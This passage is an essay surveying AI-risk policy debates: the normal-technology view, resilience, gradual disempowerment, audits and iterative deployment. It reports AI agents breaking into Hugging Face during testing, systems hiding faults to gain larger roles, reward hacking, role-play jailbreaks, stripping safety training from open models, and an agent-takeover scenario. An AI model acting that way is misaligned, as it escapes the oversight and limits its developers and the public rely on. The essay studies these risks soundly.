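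Narayanan and Kapoor think power matters more than intelligence, whereas many people who fear superintelligence reason that a system would get its way by being cleverer. People today are biologically almost the same as their distant ancestors but have far more control over their surroundings, because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another tool, so they compare AI acting alone with people who have AI to help them.

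Narayanan and Kapoor describe loss of control as a sequence in which a system becomes more capable, gains power as a result, and uses that power to escape control. People who expect superintelligence usually doubt that anyone can stop a very capable system from gaining power, so they concentrate on alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities may keep rising indefinitely, but want to limit what systems can do in the world so that the more capable ones don't gain power.

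Engineers already have many ways to control automated systems. Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets access only to what its task requires, so an agent that books travel cannot open payroll records. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which high-speed trading programs probably played a part, regulators introduced new automatic trading halts. Other methods include audits, continuous monitoring, and designing systems whose actions people can undo. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of this kind of supervision.

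People could not supervise AI that could talk them into anything. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, or at forecasting events such as elections. They give little weight to experiments in which a model persuades someone to give a £20 bonus to charity, since people often give to charity anyway. That is reasonable, but it makes the prediction hard to test, because experimenters cannot ethically try to persuade people to seriously harm themselves.

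"AI as Normal Technology" addresses the fear that a machine told to make paperclips would seize the world's resources to make more of them. It argues that the machine would have to prove itself in less important jobs long before anyone gave it that much power. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might run red lights or steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

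Testing AI on small jobs before giving it larger ones works well against a system too literal-minded to hide its faults, but less well against the kind Carlsmith worries about, which behaves well on small jobs because it understands that misbehaving would keep it from getting larger ones. Narayanan and Kapoor call this kind of deception an important engineering problem, and say developers can examine a system's internal workings, use other AI systems to look for deception, and add further defences. This may work, but only if detection improves as fast as deception does, and the way organisations adopt technology does not guarantee that.

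Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, by which they mean that research might show the true risk is zero. They compare it to an asteroid called YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the question. The risk of nuclear war is different because it depends on decisions that nobody has made yet. If research could settle the question of misalignment too, that is an excellent reason to fund it, which is much of what people who think the risks are neglected want.

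Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is a normal technology, its most important dangers are ones that earlier technologies also brought, such as inequality, surveillance, bad working conditions and the decline of the free press. These dangers come from people and companies using AI for their own ends, so they should be dealt with where AI is used. Markets sometimes help. Uber eventually sold its driverless-car unit, which had a notoriously poor attitude to safety, while the more careful Waymo became the leader. But social media companies have done very well despite the harms people blame on their algorithms, partly because it is so hard to prove that the algorithms caused them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same to happen with some uses of AI unless governments collect evidence early and act on it.

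### Defending a hospital

Their preferred policy is resilience, which means building defences and institutions that limit harm, and help people recover from it, whatever its source.

Suppose a criminal wants to lock a hospital's records and demand a ransom. He uses an AI model to collect facts about the staff, write a convincing email to one of them, and look for weaknesses in the hospital's software. Requiring models to refuse such requests might not stop him, because a request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a thief or a marketing department. A government could instead restrict who can have a capable model, which Narayanan and Kapoor call nonproliferation, after the policy on nuclear weapons. But they point out that models anyone can download are only months behind the best ones that companies keep to themselves.

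Resilience focuses on protecting the target of an attack, such as a hospital. An email filter catches a thief's suspicious message. If it gets through and a nurse opens it, her account gives the thief access to only a few systems. The software's makers have already used AI to find and repair some of the weaknesses he is looking for, and good backups let the hospital keep treating patients while engineers repair the damage. These defenses work without anyone knowing which AI model the thief used, or whether he used one at all.

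This approach has some precedent in computer security. In the internet's early years, teenagers could bring down major shopping sites, and self-copying programs called worms did billions of dollars of damage. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that the response was better software, faster repairs and "bug bounties" (payments to people who report weaknesses), rather than limits on who could own a computer. Programmers also built fuzzers, tools that feed software unusual inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers have long found weaknesses on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download them, yet they came to be used mainly for defence. In October 2026 Zvi Mowshowitz reported in his newsletter (*AI #190*) that a group had used ChatGPT to work out a complete attack on the Chrome browser and had claimed a $250,000 bounty for it.

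Extra defences can offset a rise in attacks, but resilience also depends on recovering from the attacks that succeed. Suppose the hospital faces 40 attacks a year and has three independent defences, each of which stops half of the attacks that reach it. Five attacks succeed. If AI quadruples the number of attacks to 160, then 20 succeed, and two more defences of the same quality bring the number back down to five. The hospital can live with five because it recovers from each of them, but society could not count on recovering from each of five engineered plagues.

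Narayanan and Kapoor would use the same approach against plagues, focusing on the steps before a pathogen is released. A terrorist with instructions from a chatbot still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders, and governments can track dangerous materials and pay trusted experts to look for gaps. These measures would also help against terrorists who don't use AI. But they have to work nearly every time, so the case for also restricting a model that would be unusually useful to a terrorist is much stronger than for ransom attacks.

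Narayanan and Kapoor think that relying on restrictions on AI would leave society more fragile. Nuclear nonproliferation has been partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the methods for building AI are widely known. One discovery that made capable models cheap to train could defeat the policy, and hospitals that had trusted it would be badly prepared. Restriction would also leave a few companies supplying everyone, so one flaw could expose thousands of products at once, as happened when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They also fear that governments would keep extending their powers as each new limit failed. The American government once treated encryption software as a weapon and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some, though encryption later made online banking possible.

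Narayanan and Kapoor do not reject every restriction. They regard limits on chip exports as modest, and they think testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. *Converging Risks*, from the Federation of American Scientists, goes further. It recommends delaying and restricting access to capabilities that favour attackers, and warns that resilience "should not excuse preventable upstream risks". A RAND paper is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's view, as it emphasises how people use models and what surrounds them more than how developers build them.

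The hardest problem for resilience comes from the normal-technology view's own account of adoption. If institutions take years to change how they work, hospitals and small-town governments will also be slow to adopt the defences, while attackers can use a new model the day it comes out. Global Security Mag's *“AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders”, UK official warns* quotes Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, on why the attackers' advantage may be smaller than this suggests. An attacker whose AI agent enters the wrong network risks arrest, whereas a defender's mistakes usually lead to discipline or a lawsuit at worst. Krell suggests that organisations approve low-risk, easily reversed repairs in advance. The idea is sensible, though his company sells security and many of the weakest targets have nobody to carry it out.

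Nobody knows whether AI will help cyber attackers or defenders more in the end. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) collects nine arguments for each side. Joshua Saxe, who used to lead AI security at Meta, says in ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?* that AI has favoured defenders so far.

### What they concede about neglect

In their autumn 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor agree with people in AI safety and effective altruism that societies spend far too little on defence against catastrophes. In 2019, before Covid, a panel convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned that a respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people. It estimated that adequate preparation would cost $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries, or $8–16 billion a year if the whole world paid at that rate. Since the 2009 flu pandemic, at least 11 high-level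 panels have recommended improvements, most of which governments never made. Even after Covid, governments provided only a fraction of the money needed. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that voters reward politicians for disaster relief but not for disaster preparation.

Narayanan and Kapoor think cybersecurity is in an even worse state, because its experts have no tradition of studying catastrophes. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, does not insure against severe cyberattacks backed by governments. Five years ago Narayanan was teaching his students that a chain of failures might bring down nearly the whole internet for a long time. He and Kapoor therefore think Dario Amodei's warning that groups of AI agents might take over the internet deserves study, even if he exaggerates.

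Proponents of the view that advanced AI is a normal technology concede that people are neglecting dangers that AI could make much worse, and that this neglect shows up in budgets as well as in arguments. But they deny that the remedy is more work on alignment or more talk of extinction. In their view, AI amplifies dangers that already exist. They think warnings of extinction are usually sincere but wrong, and that these warnings harm the cause of safety.

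Their evidence of harm is weaker. They observe that the summer's attacks by AI agents made few headlines, while Jacob Coxon's resignation and his prediction of extinction made many. In Gallup's polls, only about half a percent of Americans name AI or advances in technology as the country's most important problem, although when asked, many say they are concerned. But if the attacks were getting little attention before Coxon spoke, he cannot have diverted much from them. He may even have made some people curious about what the agents had done.

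Resilience is politically harder to achieve than restriction. As Narayanan and Kapoor admit, a president can restrict a few companies with an order, but preparing thousands of hospitals takes laws, money and cooperation between agencies, and the American government is bad at all of this. Resilience may therefore never happen, even if it is the better policy.

### When the system acts before anyone releases it

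The slow stages depend on some separation between the people who make a technology and the people who have to fit it into their work, and inside an AI company there is hardly any. Mowshowitz reports that the amount of code written at Anthropic is growing exponentially. The company outgrew GitHub, the service most programmers use to store and share their work. A small team built a replacement in five months, which is less time than many hospitals would need to choose a supplier.

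Fast adoption in the AI industry matters more than it would in, say, shoemaking, because AI companies use AI to develop better AI. Capabilities might therefore rise quickly while everyone else was still adapting. Christiano, the co-inventor of learning from human preferences, predicts much faster progress within a year or two for this reason in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), a series of public lectures. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the automation of research to grow gradually. An August 2026 essay in *At a glance*, their list of essays, argues from two case studies that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. They also said in 2025 that the speed of invention hardly affects the dangers, because these arise mainly when people put AI to use.

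The events of 2026 have damaged the paperclip argument, which assumes that people hand over power gradually, as a system earns their trust. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face when nobody had released them or given them authority over anything outside a test.

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit that they paid too little attention to the dangers of developing and testing AI and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also say they underestimated how uneven AI's abilities are, so they did not expect such rapid progress in hacking. They now think it plausible that AI will upset the balance between attackers and defenders, and they call for urgent action.

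But Kapoor and Narayanan keep most of their view. They say known methods of control would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and they want companies to be legally liable for what their agents do. They would give extra funding to control, which limits what agents can do whatever their aims, before alignment. They also want standards for how AI companies run themselves, so that staff use the controls they have. These proposals naturally extend the 2025 essay, since they still aim to keep capable systems from gaining power but start earlier. The proposals give up some protection, however, because a hospital's caution about using AI does not restrain an agent inside a laboratory. Safety there depends on the companies, which Kapoor and Narayanan say they trusted too much.

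People discovered the agents' misconduct while the agents were still far from able to do serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done, and the public reacted fiercely. Kapoor and Narayanan take some comfort from this, and see it as support for their expectation that dangers will grow gradually and give people time to respond. It is some support, but an agent that hid its misconduct well would not be in the record, and a warning is useful only if people can still act on it.

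Christiano thinks there may soon be billions of AI agents that are better than the best humans at almost everything and think much faster, and that a group of them might overthrow a government as early as 2027. If companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could, he would put the chance of a takeover at about one in two. Resilience would help little in his scenario, because the agents would attack the officials, networks and power supplies that any recovery depends on. His figure is a personal judgement, and the agents he describes do not exist yet. But the objection does not require a figure that high, because defences limit damage from any source only as long as somebody is in a position to run them.

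Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that people will have AI on their side too, and that officials should defend against specific dangers instead of treating a rogue agent as an unlimited danger. Their examples are cyberattacks, biological weapons and military AI. Military AI is an awkward example for them, because their 2025 essay left it out of its analysis, and armies are the organisations most likely to give a machine dangerous power on purpose. Thompson worries that even the developers don't know all the specific dangers. Officials can't write a plan for a danger nobody has thought of, although general preparations such as spare capacity and manual controls would help with some surprises.

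Much of what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend would make sense even if they are wrong about superintelligence, including early warning systems, compulsory incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and more money for research on risk. They also recommend making powerful models widely available, so that defenders can use them and no company becomes too dominant. They admit that this might make a superintelligence harder to control, and advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. Changing course will be difficult because, unlike a restriction, a model that thousands of people have downloaded cannot be withdrawn.

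## The case that the two concerns need not compete

Some writers on AI policy think enough measures suit both camps, as several of Narayanan and Kapoor's do, that nobody has to choose between present harms and human-level AI. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, call the perceived gulf between the camps a mistake. They say people worried about the distant future should care about today's policies and research because these could shape what comes later. People working on privacy or bias, they add, could use the other camp's forecasts.

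Baum proposes a different division of AI researchers, between "societalists", who want AI to benefit society, and "intellectualists", who develop it for its own sake. A researcher worried about biased sentencing and one worried about superintelligence would be allies against colleagues who think the consequences are someone else's responsibility. Baum often advises starting with present harms, since researchers and officials already care about them. He expects the habit of thinking about consequences to last until today's distant problems are close. Officials who learn how AI works by writing rules for driverless cars would also be better prepared for more capable systems.

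One problem with Baum's division is that almost everybody claims to be a societalist. OpenAI and Google DeepMind say they are developing human-level AI for the benefit of humanity, a claim their critics dispute. The division also leaves out money, which now drives AI development at least as much as curiosity does. Researchers' good intentions offer little protection if their employers can overrule them.

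His example of shared technical research is better. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, then at Google, and colleagues described ways a cleaning robot might go wrong. It might knock over a vase to cross the room faster. If it earned reward for seeing no mess, it might switch off its camera. These faults are small versions of what Carlsmith fears, and a manufacturer has to fix them to sell the robot. Work on learning from human preferences, which two of the same researchers helped publish in 2017, also came from this overlap.

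### Agreeing without settling the argument

People in politics often reach what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein in 1995 called an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which they support the same measure for different reasons and leave their deeper dispute unsettled. For example, two voters can support the same law to protect an endangered plant, one because she thinks people have a duty to nature and the other because the plant might contain a useful drug.

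Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, recommend this approach for AI policy. They think it could succeed, for example, with norms about when researchers should openly publish their work. They also warn that such an agreement can be brittle, that it may be only a stopgap, and that the parties may settle on principles too vague to guide anyone.

The dispute over the 2023 pause letter shows how easily people can miss this kind of agreement. The two sides argued in public about extinction, though both wanted watermarks to help people tell real media from synthetic media. The letter proposed them among other measures. Gebru, Bender and their co-authors replied that they supported this too, but that the letter's fearmongering and hype overshadowed it.

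Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, suggest that the camps borrow the methods companies use to manage risk. They would chart each danger by its likelihood and impact, then decide whether to tolerate it, reduce it, pass it on to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. A chemical company, for instance, has to prevent spills this year and also prepare for the day when its whole business model becomes untenable.

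A company, however, has a board that can end the discussion and divide the budget, whereas nobody has that authority over the whole debate about AI. The chart also needs a probability of extinction, which is what the two sides disagree about. Sætra and Danaher admit that some critics would refuse to take part. Bender has called people worried about extinction "not natural allies" of those concerned with present harms, and critics who think discussing extinction serves powerful interests will not want it on the chart.

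### When smaller harms add up

A more ambitious way to reconcile the two concerns is to argue that present harms could themselves grow into an existential catastrophe. The Trust & Technology Initiative's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* warns that biased software, unemployment and the growing power of technology companies could together lock in much more extreme inequality. On Prunkl and Whittlestone's dimensions, this scenario combines modest capabilities with lasting and extreme effects.

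*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes to catastrophe. On the decisive route, a superintelligence or something close to it causes an abrupt disaster. On the accumulative route, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time until an event it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

She imagines the world in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have ruined public debate, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments that no longer trust one another fail to organise a joint response. Regional conflicts turn into larger wars.

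Kasirzadeh considers the obvious objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. She answers that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and points to how quickly Covid disrupted economies everywhere. Tighter connection explains how a collapse could spread, but not why it would be permanent. Covid reached almost every country, and most economies recovered within a few years. Her scenario would be a terrible disaster, but to show that it would be an existential one, she would need to explain why the survivors could never rebuild.

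### From lost jobs to lost influence

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that governments and markets serve people tolerably well partly because they need people, and that AI could end this need. They trace the effects through the economy, culture and the state. The economy's effect on the state is the easiest to follow.

Suppose AI can do most work more cheaply than people can. A company that kept its staff would lose business to rivals that didn't, so companies would replace workers even when their managers would rather not. Wages would then shrink as a share of the economy. In the United States that share has stayed at around 60% for over a century, and wages are most households' main source of income.

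The government loses revenue too, because taxes on personal income and payrolls provide more than four-fifths of American federal revenue. As wages fall, the government taxes the profits of AI companies instead, and perhaps pays an income to people who have lost their jobs. This deals with the immediate hardship, but it makes the population dependent on the government and the government dependent on the AI companies. The government no longer needs a healthy, educated and cooperative population for its revenue.

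People can still vote, but other kinds of pressure have usually backed up their votes. A strike costs employers and the treasury money, and a government that orders soldiers to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will refuse. People without jobs cannot strike, and automated police would carry out the order. If the government later cuts the payments or ignores an election, its citizens have few ways left to make it change course, so the loss could be permanent.

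No machine in this chain has to deceive anyone or seek power. Every system might do exactly what its owner asks. Alignment would therefore not be enough to prevent the outcome, and Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

Kulveit and colleagues' main evidence about the state comes from countries that depend on oil revenue. Political scientists call these rentier states, and many of them tax their citizens lightly and largely ignore them. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross found that oil wealth tends to accompany less democratic government. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo later followed countries over much longer periods, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), and found no general tendency for oil to make them more authoritarian. Norway was a firmly established democracy before it found oil and remains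 one. So the link between taxes and political rights is weaker than the argument requires, at least where democracy is already strong. However, even the richest oil state still needs human soldiers and officials, and Kulveit and colleagues describe a state that might not.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. leave out the public. He argues that they describe pressures that reinforce one another and hardly any that push back, so society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He has good historical reason to expect resistance, and he thinks the mere expectation of advanced AI could provoke a major social conflict.

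This makes a smooth decline less likely. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice the decline and stop it, but argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence laws and opinion, and that any country that held back might fall behind others. The timing of the resistance probably matters most, because workers who object while employers still need them can win a great deal, but have nothing to withhold once they are no longer needed.

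That gives trade unions and people worried about extinction a common interest. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which people lose their jobs and then cannot afford to live, and concludes that much of the remedy lies in managing how society adopts AI and meeting people's needs. A union might ask for the same things for reasons unrelated to existential risk.

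But the common interest covers only some present harms. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that not every social risk from AI has existential implications. The biased hospital software that Obermeyer studied should be fixed whether or not it adds to existential risk. The chain also assumes machines that can replace nearly everyone, which is close to human-level AI as defined here. Someone who thinks such machines are centuries away will consider gradual disempowerment about as remote as a sudden takeover.

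### Audits of frontier developers

Independent audits are a good test of whether the camps can agree on a measure. Illinois's 2026 law SB 315 provides for such audits of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models.

People concerned with present harms have long favoured outside checks. After *Gender Shades* exposed errors in three companies' face-analysis programs, Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini tested new versions for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had improved, most of all on darker-skinned women. But programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the original study had not named, misclassified 31% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women. Public testing seems to have helped, though mainly at the companies the first study had named.

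Buolamwini and her colleagues could test those programs because they were on sale. Outsiders cannot test an agent that exists only in a company's laboratory, which is where OpenAI's agents were when they broke into Hugging Face. An auditor with a legal right to enter could check whether test systems can reach the internet and whether staff follow the company's own safety rules, as people who fear loss of control want. The same auditor could ask what the company knows about bias in its products or how it treats the workers who label its data. Both sides could therefore support giving auditors this right without accepting each other's view of the future.

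The agreement is harder to maintain once someone has to specify what the auditor checks. An audit confined to catastrophic risks may never cover the Kenyan labellers. An audit of frontier developers would also miss the program in Obermeyer's study, which was far from the frontier. Someone concerned mainly with hospital patients could reasonably support such a law and still think it mostly benefits other people.

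Vague duties can make an audit law nearly useless. Since 2023, New York City has enforced a law requiring employers who use certain automated hiring tools to publish an audit for bias. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. The law left employers so much room to decide whether it applied to them that the researchers could not tell who was breaking it. Stix and Maas worry about this kind of vagueness, and a law on catastrophic risks could fail in the same way.

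### Open weights and a halt to training

When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can run, study and change the model. Researchers can look for bias without asking permission, and a hospital can use the model on its own computers without sending patients' records to a technology firm.

People who fear catastrophe answer that users can also remove a published model's safeguards. Pranav Gade and colleagues reported in *BadLlama* (2023) that they had removed the safety training from one of Meta's published language models for less than $200, while keeping its general abilities. This matters little when the model is weak, but it might matter enormously if the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

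Both present and future harms give people reasons to support or oppose publishing a model's weights. People have used openly published image models to make sexual pictures of children, so some campaigners against present harms want restrictions. Someone worried about gradual disempowerment might welcome open models because they stop a few companies from controlling everything, or oppose them because they make it cheaper to replace workers. Companies could let approved researchers examine a model before, or instead of, publishing its weights. That would help researchers look for bias, but a hospital using the model would still depend on the company.

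Even Jacob Coxon, who fears extinction, and Gebru and Torres, who dismiss that fear, could in principle support the same law to halt the training of more capable models. This is the kind of agreement Sunstein describes. Their alliance would probably last until someone proposed lifting the ban. If researchers solved alignment, Coxon would have much less reason to keep the ban, while Gebru and Torres would still object to the whole project of building more capable models.

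Many other people concerned with the present would oppose a halt from the start. It would not fix software already in use, and it might delay better medicines. It might not prevent gradual disempowerment either. A halt would prevent the worst of it if today's models are not good enough to replace most workers. But if they are good enough and companies are merely slow to adopt them, jobs would keep disappearing during the halt.

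### Where agreement gives out

Money spent on a measure that both sides like could instead go to something one side likes more. Suppose two funders have £5 million each. One cares only about present harms and the other only about the risks of human-level AI. Each can fund specialised work on its own concern or a shared project, such as better audits. Money spent on the shared project does 60% as much good for each concern as the same amount spent on specialised work for that concern. The table gives the benefits as the equivalent spending on specialised work.

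| How they spend it | Benefit to present harms | Benefit to human-level AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each pays for its own specialised work | £5 million | £5 million |
| Both pay for the shared project | £6 million | £6 million |
| Only the second funder pays for the shared project | £8 million | £3 million |

Both do better by cooperating whenever the shared project does more than half as much good for each concern as specialised work would. At 40%, they would get £4 million each from cooperating and would do better to keep their money separate. So the concerns may not have to compete even when the budget is fixed, but that depends on how much the work overlaps, which nobody has measured.

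The last row shows why such an agreement may not hold. If either funder pays for the shared project, the other gains by spending its own money on specialised work. Cooperation is easier for real funders because they usually care at least a little about both concerns and deal with each other repeatedly. Distrust makes it harder, and there was plenty of distrust after the exchanges of 2023.

Some measures also work against each other. Kasirzadeh thinks the decisive risk calls for centralised control, with international monitoring of advanced AI much like that for nuclear weapons. For accumulative risk, she wants many separate bodies that each watch one part of society and share their findings. She would combine the two approaches. But an authority able to monitor every large computing centre in the world would have great power over AI, and her accumulative risks include surveillance and the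 erosion of rights. Courts and elected governments could limit that authority, though stricter limits might make it easier for a developer to avoid its inspectors.

The shared technical research has a limit as well. Obermeyer and his colleagues could show that the hospital software was wrong because they could see from medical records which patients were actually ill. Most work on present harms relies on this kind of check. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also addresses how to supervise a system when checking everything would take too long, but even then people can inspect a sample and trust their judgement of it.

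A system more capable than its overseers may produce work that they cannot judge even with unlimited time. It might propose a change to a power grid that no engineer fully understands, and the engineers would have no independent record to check it against. To study this problem before such systems exist, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used a small, weak model in place of human supervisors to train a much stronger one, GPT-4, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). On standard language tasks, their best method brought GPT-4 close to the level of its predecessor, GPT-3.5, and well above its supervisor. The method worked much less well for predicting which of a chatbot's answers people would prefer, a task closer to what alignment requires.

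This research has some use today, because companies already ask models to write more code than their staff can read. But a campaigner against biased hospital software has little reason to fund it, and fixing all such software would not teach anyone how to supervise a machine whose work no human can check. People who believe such machines are coming will want money spent on that problem in particular.

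## Can human-level AI be made safe by trial and error?

A machine whose work nobody can check is less frightening if people can let it make mistakes and then correct them. Most technologies became safe in roughly this way. The fifth premise of the charge of neglect is that trial and error won't be enough for human-level AI, because one mistake might be an irrecoverable failure, after which nobody can correct anything and try again.

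### How airliners became safe

LeCun is probably the best-known defender of trial and error in AI. He compared early safety work to making turbojets safe before anyone had invented one. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes his view that AI will become safe through "a process of iterative refinement", as cars and aeroplanes did, and that getting it slightly wrong may hurt some people.

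In the TIME interview *Yann LeCun*, LeCun says that people like Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first to warn about superintelligence, imagine someone turning on a superintelligent system and immediately losing control of it. He compares this to building the first transatlantic jet in 1960 and sending it over the ocean untested with a thousand people aboard, which he says nobody would be stupid enough to do. He adds that anyone can think of hundreds of ways for a turbojet to blow up, but designing a reliable one takes expertise.

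The history of the Comet, a British jet airliner, supports him up to a point. The Comet began carrying passengers in 1952, and in January 1954 one broke up in the air near Elba. The airline grounded the rest, engineers changed whatever they thought might have failed, and flights resumed in March. About two weeks later another Comet broke up near Naples. This time investigators put a fuselage in a tank and pumped water in and out of it to imitate the pressure changes of thousands of flights, until the metal, weakened by repeated stretching, cracked near the corner of a window. A redesigned Comet made the first commercial jet crossing of the Atlantic in October 1958.

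The engineers' first repair to the Comet was wrong, and they found out only because a second aircraft crashed. The two accidents killed 56 people. TIME added an editor's note to LeCun's remarks saying that thousands of passengers died in the process that made flying safe. LeCun allows for this by admitting that mistakes may hurt some people. But the process worked because the investigators were alive, could recover the wreckage, and could keep the other Comets on the ground while they looked for the cause. A capable enough AI system might hide the evidence or stop people from switching off its copies.

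LeCun thinks engineers can prevent this by building in objectives that a system cannot violate, whatever task it is doing. He says writing these guardrails would be somewhat like writing laws for people. But human laws have loopholes, and courts and police deal with the people who use them. Bengio fears a system that finds loopholes faster than anyone can close them. LeCun also says nobody has a good design for a superintelligent system yet, so he cannot test his guardrails on one.

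### Wildavsky's case against anticipation

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the general argument for trial and error in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted it with anticipation, in which people try to work out a technology's dangers beforehand and hold it back until they have dealt with them. He called this "trial without error" and thought it often made people less safe.

Suppose a government bans a preservative that people have eaten for fifty years, because huge doses give rats cancer. Food companies switch to a newer chemical that nobody has studied for as long, and it may turn out to be worse. Contemporary Thinkers, a website about political writers, lists this risk among Wildavsky's arguments, along with his observation that most improvements in medicine and manufacturing came from trial and error. If a regulation requires everyone to follow the safest current practice,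 nobody can try other practices and discover a safer one.

The sociologist James Short (1990) reviewed Wildavsky's book in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* and explained that Wildavsky preferred anticipation to trial and error only if people could predict a danger well and also knew what to do about it. A town that floods every spring, for example, can reasonably build a wall before the next flood. Without both kinds of knowledge, Wildavsky expected prevention to waste money and perhaps do harm. By this rule, AI looks like an easy case for trial and error, since nobody can say exactly how a superintelligence would fail or what would reliably prevent it.

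Another part of his theory, the "rule of sacrifice," suggests the opposite. It holds that a whole system stays stable because its parts take risks and some of them fail. When a restaurant closes, for instance, people in the town can still eat elsewhere, and the next owner avoids the same mistake. This works only if the damage is confined to the part that fails. As Short observes, backups and competing firms protect the whole only when they fail independently of one another, and in large, tightly connected systems they may not. If a single AI failure could end human control everywhere, the trial puts the whole system at risk.

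Ten years earlier, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had considered this kind of case in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, describing a situation so precarious that the slightest error could spread and cause a catastrophe. They wrote that people would then need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover, instead of reacting to those they could overcome. Wildavsky's argument therefore supports trial and error for most uses of AI, but it does not answer someone who believes that an irrecoverable failure is a serious possibility.

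Short also disputes Wildavsky's inference that, because life keeps getting safer, new technologies must bring more safety than danger. He replies that much of the improvement came from scientists and health officials who discovered hazards by looking for them, which is closer to anticipation than to trial and error. He also objects that Wildavsky added up benefits and harms for society as a whole and paid little attention to who suffers the harms. This objection applies to AI, since the people who would suffer most from a developer's error may never have agreed to the risk.

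### OpenAI's series of systems

Iterative deployment applies Wildavsky's approach to AI by releasing the technology to society a little at a time. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in 2025, says the company used to picture AGI as a sudden moment when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. In that case, people could prepare only by practicing on weak systems, treating them with more caution than they seemed to need. OpenAI now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, so it expects to learn what it needs along the way.

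Trial and error often works for ordinary faults. Soon after ChatGPT's release in 2022, users found they could get around its refusals by asking it to play a character with no rules. OpenAI could then train later versions to resist the trick. The company's testers would have struggled to think of everything that millions of people tried in the first few weeks.

OpenAI gives its 2019 language model GPT-2 as an example of the older thinking. GPT-2 could write a few coherent paragraphs, and OpenAI at first withheld the full model for fear that people would misuse it. Miles Brundage, who was closely involved in that decision and later headed the company's policy research, objected that GPT-2's release was entirely consistent with iterative deployment (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). He said that OpenAI had released the model gradually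 and shared lessons at each step, and that none of this depended on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly. OpenAI did publish four versions of increasing size between February and November 2019.

Brundage was more worried about the burden of proof. He thought OpenAI's new account made concerns look alarmist unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and that without such evidence the company would "just keep shipping". The safety of iterative deployment depends on a company's willingness to delay the next system until it understands the last one, and a company that waits for proof of danger before delaying may get that proof from an accident.

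OpenAI acknowledges that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and that some failures could bring an irrecoverable loss of human thriving. If a model becomes too risky for general release, the company may offer it only to trusted users, or release tools the AI has developed instead of the AI itself. These precautions are sensible, but a few hundred trusted users will find fewer problems than millions of ordinary ones, so OpenAI would get less feedback as its systems became more dangerous.

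Robert Trager, who co-directs a research programme on AI governance at Oxford, told Fortune that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and each changes little. He was not convinced that OpenAI's systems would differ so little from one another. In an earlier statement, OpenAI proposed releasing weaker systems first to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios. But it also said that an AGI able to speed up its own development might cause major changes surprisingly quickly. It expected the final stages to go fast even if the transition started slowly, which would leave people little time to learn when they most needed it.

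### When correction comes too late

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, doubted that people could react fast enough to control their machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), he observed that a car may hit a wall before its driver can see it and stop. He thought people might eventually understand any machine they built, but perhaps only long after it had finished its task.

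Wiener also pointed out that people need to know when to act. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles but be unable to stand up because he cannot sense the position of his limbs. In the same way, people with a working off switch may not know until too late that they should use it. Wiener imagined the owner of an automated bottle factory going bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production.

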